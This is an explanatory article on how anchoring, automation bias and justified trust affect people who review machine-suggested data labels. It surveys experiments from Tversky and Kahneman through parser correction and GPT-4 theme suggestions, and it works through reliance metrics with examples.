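# Anchoring in human review of automated labels: verifying one suggestion or choosing between conflicting ones

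## How people review machine-made labels

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching a category or score to an item, such as "positive" to a film review, "off-topic" to a public comment, or "blurred" to a photograph. A person can look at the item and choose a label, but increasingly a model produces the label and a person reviews it. The reviewer may see one suggested label and accept or reject it, or see two conflicting model outputs and decide which is right. In both cases, the reviewer sees a machine's answer before forming a view, and that answer may influence their judgement more than it should. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

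### What labels are for

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) built a classifier for an experiment on film reviews. They tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 5,000 labelled reviews and tested it on 500 more, of which it labelled 77.6% correctly. Each review's correct label came from the rating its writer gave the film, with 4 or lower out of 10 counted as negative and 7 or higher as positive.

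Most data comes without labels, so someone has to add them. Developers use labels to train and test models, and social scientists use them as measurements. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists content analysis, sentiment measurement and stance detection (working out which side a text takes) among the kinds of research that rely on annotated text. A wrong label teaches the model a mistake if it is in training data, distorts the model's score if it is in test data, and becomes part of the finding if it is in a study of texts.

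### Why people review labels that they used to write

Cost is the obvious reason to use machine-made labels. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how research papers on language processing report their human annotation. They spent about €6,300 of staff time coding 72 annotation tasks by hand, with at least two annotators per paper and a discussion of every disagreement. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then coded 2,667 tasks for €8,300, or about €3 a task compared with €88 by hand. The gap would have been smaller with only one annotator per paper coding by hand. The model matched the settled human answers on 79.9% of entries, while the human annotators matched one another on 79.2%.

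Models have also become good at much of the labeling work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) cites several studies in which language models outperformed human annotators at judging the relevance, topic and framing of texts. It also cites work in which models performed poorly with political-science codebooks, whose categories are complex and specific to the researchers who devised them.

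Errors therefore remain for a reviewer to catch. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged whether another model's answers to problems were correct, and people also judged the test set. GPT-4o mini and the people agreed on 91% to 95% of answers, depending on the source of the problems. *Observational Equivalence* points out that a mismatch can mean that the model was wrong, that the person was wrong, or that the text supports more than one defensible reading.

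It is harder to establish how far reviewing has replaced labelling from scratch. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that, in papers from 2018 to 2025, tasks in which people judge a model's output became much more common after 2022, while the share devoted to creating new labelled data fell. This is only indirect evidence, because judging a model's output does not always involve reviewing a suggested label. A person who rates the fluency of a machine translation, for example, sees no suggested rating. Other papers also suggest a shift towards reviewing. Lu and colleagues describe people who label the sentiment of texts as mostly verifying automatic labels, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) predicts that approving model labels will become more common.

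For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), models proposed topic tags for 257 papers, and the researchers confirmed or corrected every tag against the text. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system that accepts a label when the model is highly confident and brings in a person only for the rest.

### One film review, four formats

Suppose a film review reads: "The plot creaks and the lead is miscast, yet I have watched the last half hour three times." Its writer gave the film 8 out of 10, so the right label is positive. A model gives too much weight to the complaints and labels the review negative.

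In unaided labelling, the person sees only the text and marks it positive or negative, so their judgement is independent of any other person's or model's answer.

In verification, the person sees the text with the label "negative" beside it and accepts or rejects that label. Designers differ in how much they require of someone who accepts. For *NightIQA* (2026), a dataset of night-time photographs, four models described the faults in each picture. Where at least three agreed, their answer was already filled in when the annotator opened the form, and the annotator accepted it by leaving it unchanged. In *Project Kaleidoscope*, Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter design, used in a tool they built for testing AI applications in Singapore's public sector. Reviewers see the model's candidate label but must pick a label from the full list of options instead of simply approving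 it. This is meant to reduce automation bias, the habit of following an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Whether the extra step does so is unknown, because the three-week pilot, with eight testers, did not compare the tool with an alternative.

In pairwise choice, the reviewer sees "negative" from one model and "positive" from another and picks one. With only two possible labels, one of the outputs has to be right.

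In the remaining format, the person makes a judgement before seeing the model's answer. They read the review, commit to "positive", then see that the model answered "negative", and either keep their first answer or change it. Psychologists call this arrangement the judge-advisor system. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced it to study how people use advice from other people. The judge makes the final decision and is responsible for it, while the advisor only gives an opinion.

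Later experiments used models as advisors. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified a review from its text alone, saw the label given by a support vector machine (a type of classifier that predates large language models), and could then revise their answer. The classifier was right 86% of the time in general, but the experimenters chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half, giving them enough errors to study.

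Projects sometimes switch between formats. The two annotators in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) first corrected a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments, and agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time. They next labelled without seeing the model's answers. The researchers then returned to verification for another 160 fragments.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and accuracy

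The easiest figure for a labelling project to report is how often the reviewer agreed with the model, but it is hard to interpret. In *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on public comments about proposed US regulations, a person checked a sample of the model's labels and upheld 97 of the 102 that could be decided. The paper calls this a verification check, not a blind re-annotation, because the annotator saw each label. Agreement this high could come from an accurate model or from a reviewer who tends to accept the labels shown.

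Separating the two explanations takes a set of items whose right answers the experimenter knows. Lu and colleagues gave every participant the same 20 film reviews, on which their model was right 15 times and wrong 5 times, and measured reliance with fractions of this kind:

- over-reliance = wrong suggestions that the reviewer agreed with ÷ all wrong suggestions
- under-reliance = right suggestions that the reviewer disagreed with ÷ all right suggestions
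- accuracy = right final labels ÷ all items

A reviewer who agrees with 3 of the 5 wrong suggestions and disagrees with 3 of the 15 correct ones has an over-reliance of 3/5, or 60%, and an under-reliance of 3/15, or 20%. The final labels are right for the 12 correct suggestions the reviewer accepted and the 2 wrong ones the reviewer rejected, so accuracy is 14/20, or 70%.

The model alone would have scored 75%, so this review made the labels slightly worse. Somebody who accepted all 20 suggestions without reading anything would also have scored 75%, with over-reliance of 100% and under-reliance of zero. That person would have been more accurate than the reviewer who did read, and only over-reliance and under-reliance show how differently the two behaved.

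The arithmetic is this simple only because there are two labels. With three or more, a reviewer can correctly reject a suggestion and still choose another wrong label.

### What a first answer adds

None of these fractions records whether the suggestion changed anybody's mind. A reviewer who ends up agreeing with a wrong label may have been talked out of the right one, or may have made the same mistake as the model independently. Schemmer and colleagues regard the difference as ethically important, and they proposed two measures that capture it:

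- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected by following a right model ÷ all items on which the first answer was wrong and the model right
- relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept against a wrong model ÷ all items on which the first answer was right and the model wrong

The table shows how two imaginary reviewers, A and B, handle the same 20 film reviews in the judge-first format. Both finish with the same totals as the reviewer in the previous example.

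| First answer | Model's answer | Final answer | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 10 | 10 |
| wrong | right | right | 2 | 2 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 3 | 3 |
| right | wrong | right | 2 | 0 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | 2 |

Neither reviewer abandoned a right answer that the model shared, which is the eighth possible combination. Relative AI reliance is 2/5, or 40%, for both. Relative self-reliance is 2/4, or 50%, for reviewer A, who twice gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one. It is undefined for reviewer B, because the model's label never differed from B's first answer when that answer was right. In all three cases where B accepted a wrong label, B had already made the same mistake. Both reviewers ended with 14 right answers, but A began with 14 and B with 10.

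If both reviewers had seen the model's answer from the start, the table would have no first column and their records would be indistinguishable. Researchers therefore cannot compute either measure for ordinary verification, because both measures depend on what the reviewer would have answered alone, and the reviewer never gave that answer. A separate group of unaided labellers can show how hard each item is, but not how this reviewer would have labelled it. Asking the reviewer to answer first would provide the missing label, but the task would no longer be ordinary verification.

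Schemmer and colleagues exclude from the two measures every item on which the person's first answer matches the model's, arguing that nobody can tell from such an item whom the person relied on. They also define "over-reliance" more narrowly than Lu and colleagues, counting only cases where a person gives up a right first answer to follow a wrong model. They would therefore count two such errors for reviewer A, where the simpler fraction counts three. Lu and colleagues object that the excluded items are also informative. Reviewer B twice dropped an answer after seeing that the model's answer matched it, which may be a sign of strong distrust, and neither measure captures this.

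Real reviewers can score well on one measure and badly on the other. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) paired people with a simple decision-tree model that was right 70% of the time. When participants guessed whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, they switched to the model's right answer in 59% of the relevant cases on average, and kept their own right answer over the model's wrong one in 49%. When they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, the figures were 36% and 73%. People deferred less on the more serious question, so they accepted fewer of the model's errors but also fewer of its correct answers.

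Most research on the subject uses the judge-first format. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice, while 4 showed the advice immediately (some did both). Lu and colleagues chose to show the advice immediately because labelling pipelines commonly work that way. Much of what experimenters know about reliance therefore comes from people who had already committed to an answer, and it may not apply to people who had not.

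### One suggestion or a conflict

Reviewers might produce better labels when they see two conflicting outputs than when they see one suggestion. This could be because they have no single answer to anchor on, because the second output adds information, or because the disagreement prompts them to reread the text. The best interface would be different for each explanation.

One review format is better than another only if it makes reviewers more accurate on the same items, since a reviewer who rejects one model's output in a pairwise choice accepts another's. Lower over-reliance alone is not enough. In the 20 film reviews, a format that cut over-reliance from 3/5 to 1/5 would correct two labels, but if it also raised under-reliance from 3/15 to 5/15, two other labels would become wrong and accuracy would stay at 70%.

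## What anchoring is and how it differs from justified trust

Anchoring is the undue influence of a previously seen value on a person's judgment. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Participants then gave their own estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

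A number from a wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has on the estimate is an error. Anchoring is much harder to identify in labelling, because a model's suggestion usually carries information about the right label.

In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe how hard anchoring is to remove. In one of their experiments, trial judges averaging more than 15 years' experience read the same rape case. Those who considered a demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered a demand for 12 months, although a computer science student had made both demands. In other research they review, people still anchored after experimenters warned them about the effect and told them its direction.

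### Insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median estimate of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had time for only the first few multiplications, and those whose multiplications had produced a lower number made lower estimates.

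This explanation is called insufficient adjustment. It works best when the starting value is obviously wrong, because people then have a reason to adjust and may stop at the first value that seems acceptable. Mussweiler and colleagues object that plausible anchors also influence people, even though such anchors give them no reason to adjust.

Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility, in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* (1997). To decide whether the African share is above or below 65%, a person considers whether it could be 65%. Facts consistent with that figure, such as the size of the continent, come to mind and are still fresh when the person makes an estimate. In a later experiment, participants judged whether the average German car cost more or less than a given price, either 40,000 or 20,000 marks. They then had to recognise words as quickly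 as possible. Those who had considered the higher price were faster at recognising words linked to expensive cars, such as "Mercedes", and those who had considered the lower price were faster with words linked to cheap ones.

Later attempts to confirm the theory have been unsuccessful. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using a test from the earlier literature that they considered distinctive of the theory, and a fifth using another method. None produced evidence for selective accessibility. Other researchers still defend a role for it, and *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* argues that it operates together with insufficient adjustment.

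Most of these experiments asked for numbers, whereas a label such as "positive" or "negative" has no intermediate values at which to stop adjusting. Selective accessibility is easy to apply to labels, because a reviewer who sees "negative" can test it as a hypothesis by looking for complaints. Insufficient adjustment applies only if the reviewer mentally places the text on a scale, such as how favourable it is, and starts from the end that the suggested label indicates.

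### What a second, conflicting value should do

The two explanations lead to different expectations about a reviewer who sees "negative" and "positive" together. If people adjust from a starting point, they probably start from the output they read first. The second output may encourage them to move further, but the first should keep an advantage. If anchoring works through selective accessibility, testing each label brings evidence for it to mind, and the two effects should roughly cancel out, provided the reviewer tests both. A reviewer who stops after finding support for the first label is no better off than with a single suggestion.

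Bixter and Luhmann (2025), in *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors*, studied numerical estimates. People who saw both a low and a high anchor gave estimates between those of people who saw only one, but the anchor they saw first had more influence. When the experimenters inserted a distracting task after each anchor, this difference in influence was no longer statistically significant. Both explanations are consistent with the intermediate estimates. Adjustment more naturally explains the first anchor's greater influence, although evidence recalled for the first value might also affect the search for evidence about the second.

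The experiments in *How Multiple Anchors Affect Judgment* showed participants two anchors at once, one of them moderate. Estimates were higher when the other anchor was extremely low than when it was moderately low, the reverse of the usual effect. People relied more on the moderate anchor when the other was extreme. This suggests that they compared the two values and discounted the less believable one, which neither explanation predicts in its simple form. A designer would want reviewers to do the same with two conflicting labels, but the participants were estimating quantities, and labels may work differently.

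### Considering the opposite

If anchoring comes from one-sided evidence, asking people for evidence on the other side should reduce it even without a second value. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested this in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* with 60 car mechanics and dealers at their workplaces. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel Kadett, told some experts he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and others about 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low. Half of the experts then gave their own valuation. The other half first heard that a friend of the experimenter thought the figure was too high (or too low) and had to give arguments against the figure.

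| Experimenter's figure | Average valuation without counter-arguments | Average valuation with counter-arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 marks | 3,130 marks |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 marks | 2,783 marks |

Arguing against the figure reduced the gap between the two groups from 1,043 marks to 347. The experts could inspect the car throughout, so they did not lack information. But they may have stayed close to the customer's figure out of politeness, and the friend's doubts may have made them feel free to disagree.

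A second experiment removed that possibility by telling 31 students that the anchors were random. The students estimated the chances of two events in German politics after seeing 20% for one and 80% for the other. Beforehand, some listed three arguments that the events would happen, some listed three that they would not, and the rest listed none. The arguments moved estimates in the expected direction, but the gap between estimates made after high and low anchors did not change detectably. The arguments could therefore offset the anchor's effect but did not remove it, though with so few students only a large change in the gap could have been detected.

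An earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson (1999) had a clearer result. Participants compared the probability of a Republican winning the next US presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number, then estimated that probability. Anchoring disappeared among those who first gave a reason against the anchor, but persisted among those who gave a reason for it or no reason at all.

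In all three experiments, people produced the contrary reasons themselves. A second label on the screen gives a reviewer a chance to do the same but does not make them do it. Mussweiler and Strack also warn that people can spoil an accurate judgement by correcting for an influence that is not there. A reviewer who is asked for reasons against a correct suggestion risks making this mistake.

### Other reasons for accepting a wrong label

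A reviewer might accept the wrong label "negative" for the earlier film review, whose writer complained about the plot and the lead but had watched the last half hour three times. Anchoring is one of several possible reasons.

| Explanation | Why the reviewer accepts "negative" | What would probably prevent the error |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The label makes the complaints stand out, so the reviewer gives too little weight to the ending | Hiding the label until the reviewer has decided |
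| Automation bias | The reviewer trusts the tool and hardly weighs the text | Learning that the tool is unreliable |
| Confirmation bias | The reviewer decided after the first few words that the writer disliked the film, and read the rest to fit | Rereading with the other answer in mind; hiding the label would not help |
| Pull of previous items | The last five reviews were positive, and a negative one seems due | A different order of reviews |
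| Pre-filled default | The form already has "negative" selected, and leaving it takes no effort | An empty form with the suggestion beside it |

The outcome is the same in every row, so a record of accepted labels cannot show the cause. Several causes may also affect the same reviewer.

Previous items can influence a person's labels even when no model is involved. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined whether a crowdworker's answer depended on their previous answer, after controlling for the correct answer. In two tasks with two possible labels, reasonably accurate workers were less likely to choose a label if they had just used it. The tasks were judging whether one text followed from another and saying which of two events came first. The workers may have expected a run of identical answers to end, which is the gambler's fallacy, or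 each item may have looked different by contrast with the last.

When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, the bias was in the opposite direction. They scored a translation 0.18 standard deviations higher after one they had rated highly than after one they had rated poorly. Averaging the scores of 15 workers still left a gap of 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which would turn this shared bias into noise that averages out.

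Researchers use "anchoring" in different senses. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, use the term for the influence of the first few reviews on the scores people give to later ones. They ran 17 experiments with 1,640 annotators, and reduced the average error by starting each person on three carefully chosen reviews. No annotator saw a suggested label, so the results concern the order of items, not the effect of suggestions.

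### Following a good model is rational

A reviewer who gives way to a model may simply be making good use of it. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 70% of the time, that there are two possible labels, and that the two make errors independently. Four things can happen:

- both are right: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- the model is right and the reviewer wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
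- the model is wrong and the reviewer right: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07
- both are wrong: 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03

The reviewer and the model differ on 34% of items, and the model is right in 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%, of those cases. If the reviewer cannot tell which of those cases the model gets wrong, the best policy is to accept every suggestion, which gives labels that are 90% accurate. Always keeping their own answer would give labels that are 70% accurate. A rational reviewer could therefore accept every suggestion, so a high acceptance rate does not prove anchoring.

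The model and the reviewer are unlikely to make independent errors, because some items are hard for everyone, but the conclusion does not depend on independence. With these two accuracy rates and two labels, the model is right in at least 75% of the cases where they differ. That minimum occurs if they never make the same mistake, in which case they differ on 40% of items. If the reviewer misses every item that the model misses, the model is right every time they differ.

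Reviewers are not equally unsure about every item, however, and a reviewer with strong evidence should sometimes overrule the model. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, wrote down a formula that separates justified trust from excessive trust:

P(label | item, suggestion) ∝ P(item | label)^α × P(suggestion | label)^β × P(label)^γ

The three factors are the evidence in the item, the evidence in the model's suggestion, and the reviewer's prior belief, with weights α, β and γ. A rational reviewer weights each factor properly, so all three weights equal 1. Rastogi and colleagues represent anchoring as giving the suggestion too much weight (β above 1) and confirmation bias as giving the prior belief too much weight (γ above 1).

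Suppose a reviewer has no prior leaning and is 70% sure from the text that a review is positive, while a model that is right 90% of the time labels it negative. With β at 1, the odds in favour of "negative" are (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.7/0.3), or about 3.9 to 1, the same 79%. With β at 2, the odds rise to about 35 to 1. The reviewer becomes far too confident but still chooses "negative", so the anchoring can't be seen from the chosen label.

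Suppose the text is clearer and the reviewer is 95% sure that it is positive. With β at 1, the odds of "negative" are 9 ÷ 19, or about 0.5 to 1, and the reviewer rightly keeps "positive". With β at 2, they are 81 ÷ 19, or about 4.3 to 1, and the reviewer wrongly switches to "negative". Excessive weight on a suggestion changes labels only where the reviewer had good enough evidence to overrule it, so experimenters need to include such items to detect anchoring. How well a suggestion should seem to fit the text before the reviewer accepts it depends on how often the model is right.

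One limitation of the formula that matters for labelling is that it can't distinguish anchoring from automation bias. Both put too much weight on the suggestion, so both would appear as β above 1. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have studied anchoring to AI as part of automation bias.

### Two experiments on anchoring to a model

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people anchor less when they have more time. They recruited 47 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to predict whether students would pass a class. The workers saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures and hours of study. The model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier.

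Each worker began with 15 practice cases. In each one, they gave an answer and then saw the model's prediction and the correct result. The experimenters told the workers that the model was 85% accurate, and chose practice cases on which this was true. The model's accuracy on the test data was 66.5%.

In the main part, workers saw the model's prediction before answering. Eight of the 36 cases were probes, in which the experimenters had reversed a correct prediction. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, and the limit changed in random order between blocks of nine cases. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions with 10 seconds per case and 67% with 25. On the other cases, they disagreed with the model only about 10% of the time, whatever the limit.

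The statistical evidence for the time effect is weak. The estimated increase was 1 percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8, and each worker saw only two probes at each time limit. No group worked without the model, so we cannot tell from the experiment how many of the reversed predictions people would have got wrong anyway.

The second experiment did include such a group. This time 479 workers predicted the results of 40 students, and the experimenters withheld three of the ten facts from the model so that people would know things it did not. Its accuracy was 60%, but workers again heard that it was 85%. One group worked alone, with 25 seconds per case. Four groups saw the model's predictions:

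- one had about 18 seconds for every case
- one had 10 or 25 seconds at random
- one had 25 seconds when the model's confidence was low and 10 when it was high
- one had the same limits as the previous group and also saw whether the model's confidence was "low" or "high"

The table gives accuracy over all cases, and over those where the model was both wrong and unsure.

| Group | All cases | Model wrong, with low confidence |
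|---|---|---|
| No model | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time set by confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time set by confidence, confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Wrong predictions clearly changed people's answers. On the cases in the right-hand column, workers whose time depended on the model's confidence had the same 25 seconds as those working alone but were 24 percentage points less accurate. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that anchoring reduced accuracy when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy was almost identical in all five groups, however, so the model's correct predictions must have roughly offset the effect of its wrong ones.

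### Collins's objection

The economist Collins (2025) disputes this conclusion in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, arguing that the workers did what they should have done with the information they had. The experimenters told them the model was 85% accurate and arranged the practice cases to confirm it. Collins would therefore call the prediction a prior, a reasonable starting belief, rather than an anchor. Anyone who gives weight to an imperfect source will do worse when it is wrong, and can avoid this only by ignoring the source, which also means losing its correct answers.

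The earlier calculation shows roughly how strong this objection is. Workers alone were right about 62% of the time. If a model were right 85% of the time and its errors were independent of theirs, it would be right in about 78% of disagreements. Given what the workers had been led to believe, deferring to the model was usually the better choice.

Collins also argues that disagreement is a poor measure of adjustment. A worker who starts from the model's answer and moves away from it looks the same in the data as one who defers to the model unless there is a clear reason not to. The effect of time does not distinguish the two workers, because a rational worker with 25 seconds would also learn more facts about the student and find more good reasons to disagree.

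One result from the second experiment supports Collins. Workers who could see that the model's confidence was low resisted its errors more often than workers who had the same time but no such information. People who respond to information about a source's reliability are treating its output at least partly as evidence, whereas the wheel of fortune influenced people who had no reason to think it reliable.

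Collins goes further and suggests that people usually rely on models too little, citing a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 studies and found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That result is equally consistent with under-reliance on a strong model and over-reliance on a weak one. Rastogi and colleagues established that suggestions move people's answers in both directions, but their experiments don't show whether the answers moved more than was justified.

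### What a study must measure

To show anchoring in label review, a study needs unaided labels for the same items, because reviewers may make some of the model's mistakes even without seeing its suggestions. These labels should come from a separate group, since people who have already answered tend to stick to their first answer. The study also needs suggestions that the experimenter knows are wrong, including some on items where the text gives reviewers good reason to reject them.

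Ideally, the experimenter also assigns the suggestions at random. Suppose that 70% of unaided reviewers label the film review positive. The experimenter tosses a coin for each new reviewer to decide whether to show "positive" or "negative", and explains that the coin chose the label. Without anchoring, about 70% of each group should still answer "positive". If 80% do so after seeing "positive" and 60% after seeing "negative", the 20-point gap is anchoring, because the reviewers knew that the label gave no evidence about the review.

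If the experimenter didn't tell reviewers about the coin, the same gap would show only that suggestions influence people, because reviewers might reasonably assume the label came from a good model. Real reviewers have some reason to trust the suggestions they see, so in a more realistic version the experimenter would use suggestions that are right a fixed proportion of the time and tell reviewers the true proportion. The experimenter could then calculate how far a rational reviewer should move toward the suggestion, and count only movement beyond that as anchoring or automation bias.

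## Accepting or rejecting a single suggested label

In most experiments on label review, people shift their labels towards the model's answers when they see its suggestions. It is harder to tell whether the labels also get worse, and some of the shift may come from justified trust in the model.

### Correcting a parser's grammar

Computational linguists have long built grammatical datasets by having people correct a program's output. In 1993 the makers of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically annotated English, reported that correcting was faster than annotating from scratch and gave better, more consistent labels. Berzak, Huang and colleagues tested the practice again in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) and reached a less favourable conclusion.

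Their annotators were five MIT students with two months of training and five months of experience on a similar project. They annotated 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, labelling each word with its part of speech, its head (the word it depends on) and its grammatical relation to that head. In "She needs help", for example, "help" is a noun that depends on "needs" and is its object. The suggestions came from two parsers, or programs that analyse grammar: Turbo, from 2013, and RBG, from 2014. Both predate large language models.

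The experimenters assigned the students' roles at random for each sentence:

- one student annotated the sentence from scratch, and another corrected that annotation
- one corrected Turbo's output
- one corrected RBG's output
- the last student judged the results

Students correcting labels did not know whether a person or a parser had produced them. They also had to mark each line as approved, so they could not accept a label just by leaving it alone.

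The experiment produced three sets of answers treated as correct for the same sentences. The table gives the percentage of words for which each parser's head and relation both matched each set.

| Labels treated as right | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human annotations | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

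The parsers tied on the human-based labels, but each beat the other on corrections of its own output. Turbo scored 6.9 points higher on those corrections than on the human-based labels, and RBG 5.8 points higher, which removed about a third of their apparent errors. Turbo's output differed from the human-based labels on 17.7% of words, but the students who corrected it changed only 10.8%. Each parser also scored about 2.5 points higher on corrections of the other's output than on the human-based labels, because the two made some of the same choices and the students left many of them in place.

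A higher score would be justified if the parser-based labels were better. To check, the fifth student ranked the conflicting labels without knowing where they came from. The judges preferred the human-based labels to the Turbo-based ones in 64% of disagreements about parts of speech, 64% about heads and 62% about relations. They preferred the human-based labels to the RBG-based ones in 57%, 61% and 58% of disagreements, respectively, though the 57% result was not statistically significant.

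The loss of quality was small in absolute terms. The Turbo-based and human-based labels gave different heads for 444 of the 6,979 words, and the judges preferred the human-based head about 284 times. If the judges were always right, the Turbo-based labels had about 124 more wrong heads than the human-based labels, or just under 2% of the words.

The worst labels were those that a student had approved but that differed from both the other parser's label and the human-based one. The judges preferred the human-based label to these 74% to 85% of the time, compared with 52% to 58% when both parsers had proposed the approved label. Some of this difference would appear without anchoring, because a label that differs from two other sources is more likely to be wrong.

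Berzak and colleagues attribute their results to anchoring, and the design rules out several other explanations. Students who did not know the source of a label had no special reason to trust it, and those who had to mark every line were not just leaving a default in place. The judges came from the same small group and often recognised the better label when they saw the options together.

The comparison of quality is slightly uneven, though, because two people worked on each human-based label and only one on each parser-based label. The extra work may explain part of the judges' preference. The second student may also have anchored on the first student's annotation, so this compares machine suggestions with human ones, not with labelling from scratch. Neither point explains why each parser did best on its own corrected output, since both parser-based versions took the same amount of work.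 That result is strong evidence that people keep labels they would not have chosen themselves.

### Suggested themes for conversations

Grammatical guidelines settle most cases, whereas many labelling tasks leave more to interpretation. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara used 200 quotes from group conversations held in New York in 2022 about community resources and COVID vaccines. Online workers read each quote and selected any of 20 themes that applied, such as "Getting back to normal" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote in each of four groups:

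- one saw no suggestions
- one saw a list under the quote headed "Suggested tags:"
- one saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI:"
- one saw the suggested themes already highlighted in the form

A November 2023 version of GPT-4 made these suggestions. Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. The researchers also repeated part of the experiment with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston. In all, 350 people made 7,000 annotations.

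The main measure was the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to choose the theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions, depending on format |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Full consensus on GPT-4's themes rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. People who knew the suggestions came from AI found them about as helpful as people who did not know. Llama's suggestions had a smaller effect, and a majority of annotators chose 65% of its themes after seeing them.

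Researchers often have several people label each item so that individual errors cancel out, but a majority vote can magnify an influence they all share. Suppose five people decide separately, and each has a 50% chance of choosing a theme. A majority will choose it 50% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, a majority will choose it 84% of the time.

Annotators took longer with suggestions. They averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 78 or 79 seconds with a list, and 66 seconds with highlighting. Some of the increase may come from a question about the quality of the suggestions that only the assisted groups had to answer. All three groups with GPT-4's suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task than the group without them.

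Each annotator received two test questions about themes that almost everyone in an earlier trial had agreed on. The failure rate was 11.6% overall and did not differ significantly between groups. Schroeder and colleagues take this as basic evidence that people with suggestions still understood the task. But it is a weak test of over-reliance, because with about 50 people per group and two questions each, failure rates would have had to differ by roughly nine percentage points to reach statistical significance. The questions were also the clearest available, whereas suggestions should have the most influence where the text is ambiguous.

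The suggestions also made the models look much better. The researchers scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model proposes themes that annotators did not choose or misses themes that they did. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of people working without suggestions, and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. For a theme about trust and relationships with community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. For discussion of the future after the pandemic, its score stayed at 0.81 because unaided annotators already largely agreed with the model.

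GPT-4's suggestions could have changed what a social scientist using the labels concluded about vaccination. Without suggestions, a majority chose "Basing decisions on data" for 4 quotes, which made it the rarest of the personal motives for getting vaccinated. With GPT-4's list, a majority chose it for 19 quotes, and it tied for second most common.

The 19 may have been right. With 20 themes for each quote, people overlook some, and a list can remind them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, a language model correctly identified some examples that annotators had missed. One was the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which indicates that the speaker is vegetarian. An annotator who is unsure what a theme covers might also reasonably treat the model's suggestion as guidance. Schroeder and colleagues had no independently established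 right answers, so their experiment shows that suggestions changed the labels a great deal, but not that the change was excessive.

The difference between formats comes closer to showing anchoring or the effect of a default. A list and a highlighted form give the same evidence about the quote, so that evidence would not justify accepting more suggestions just because they are highlighted. Full consensus was highest with highlighting, but the significance test the researchers describe compares highlighting with no suggestions, not with the lists.

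### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

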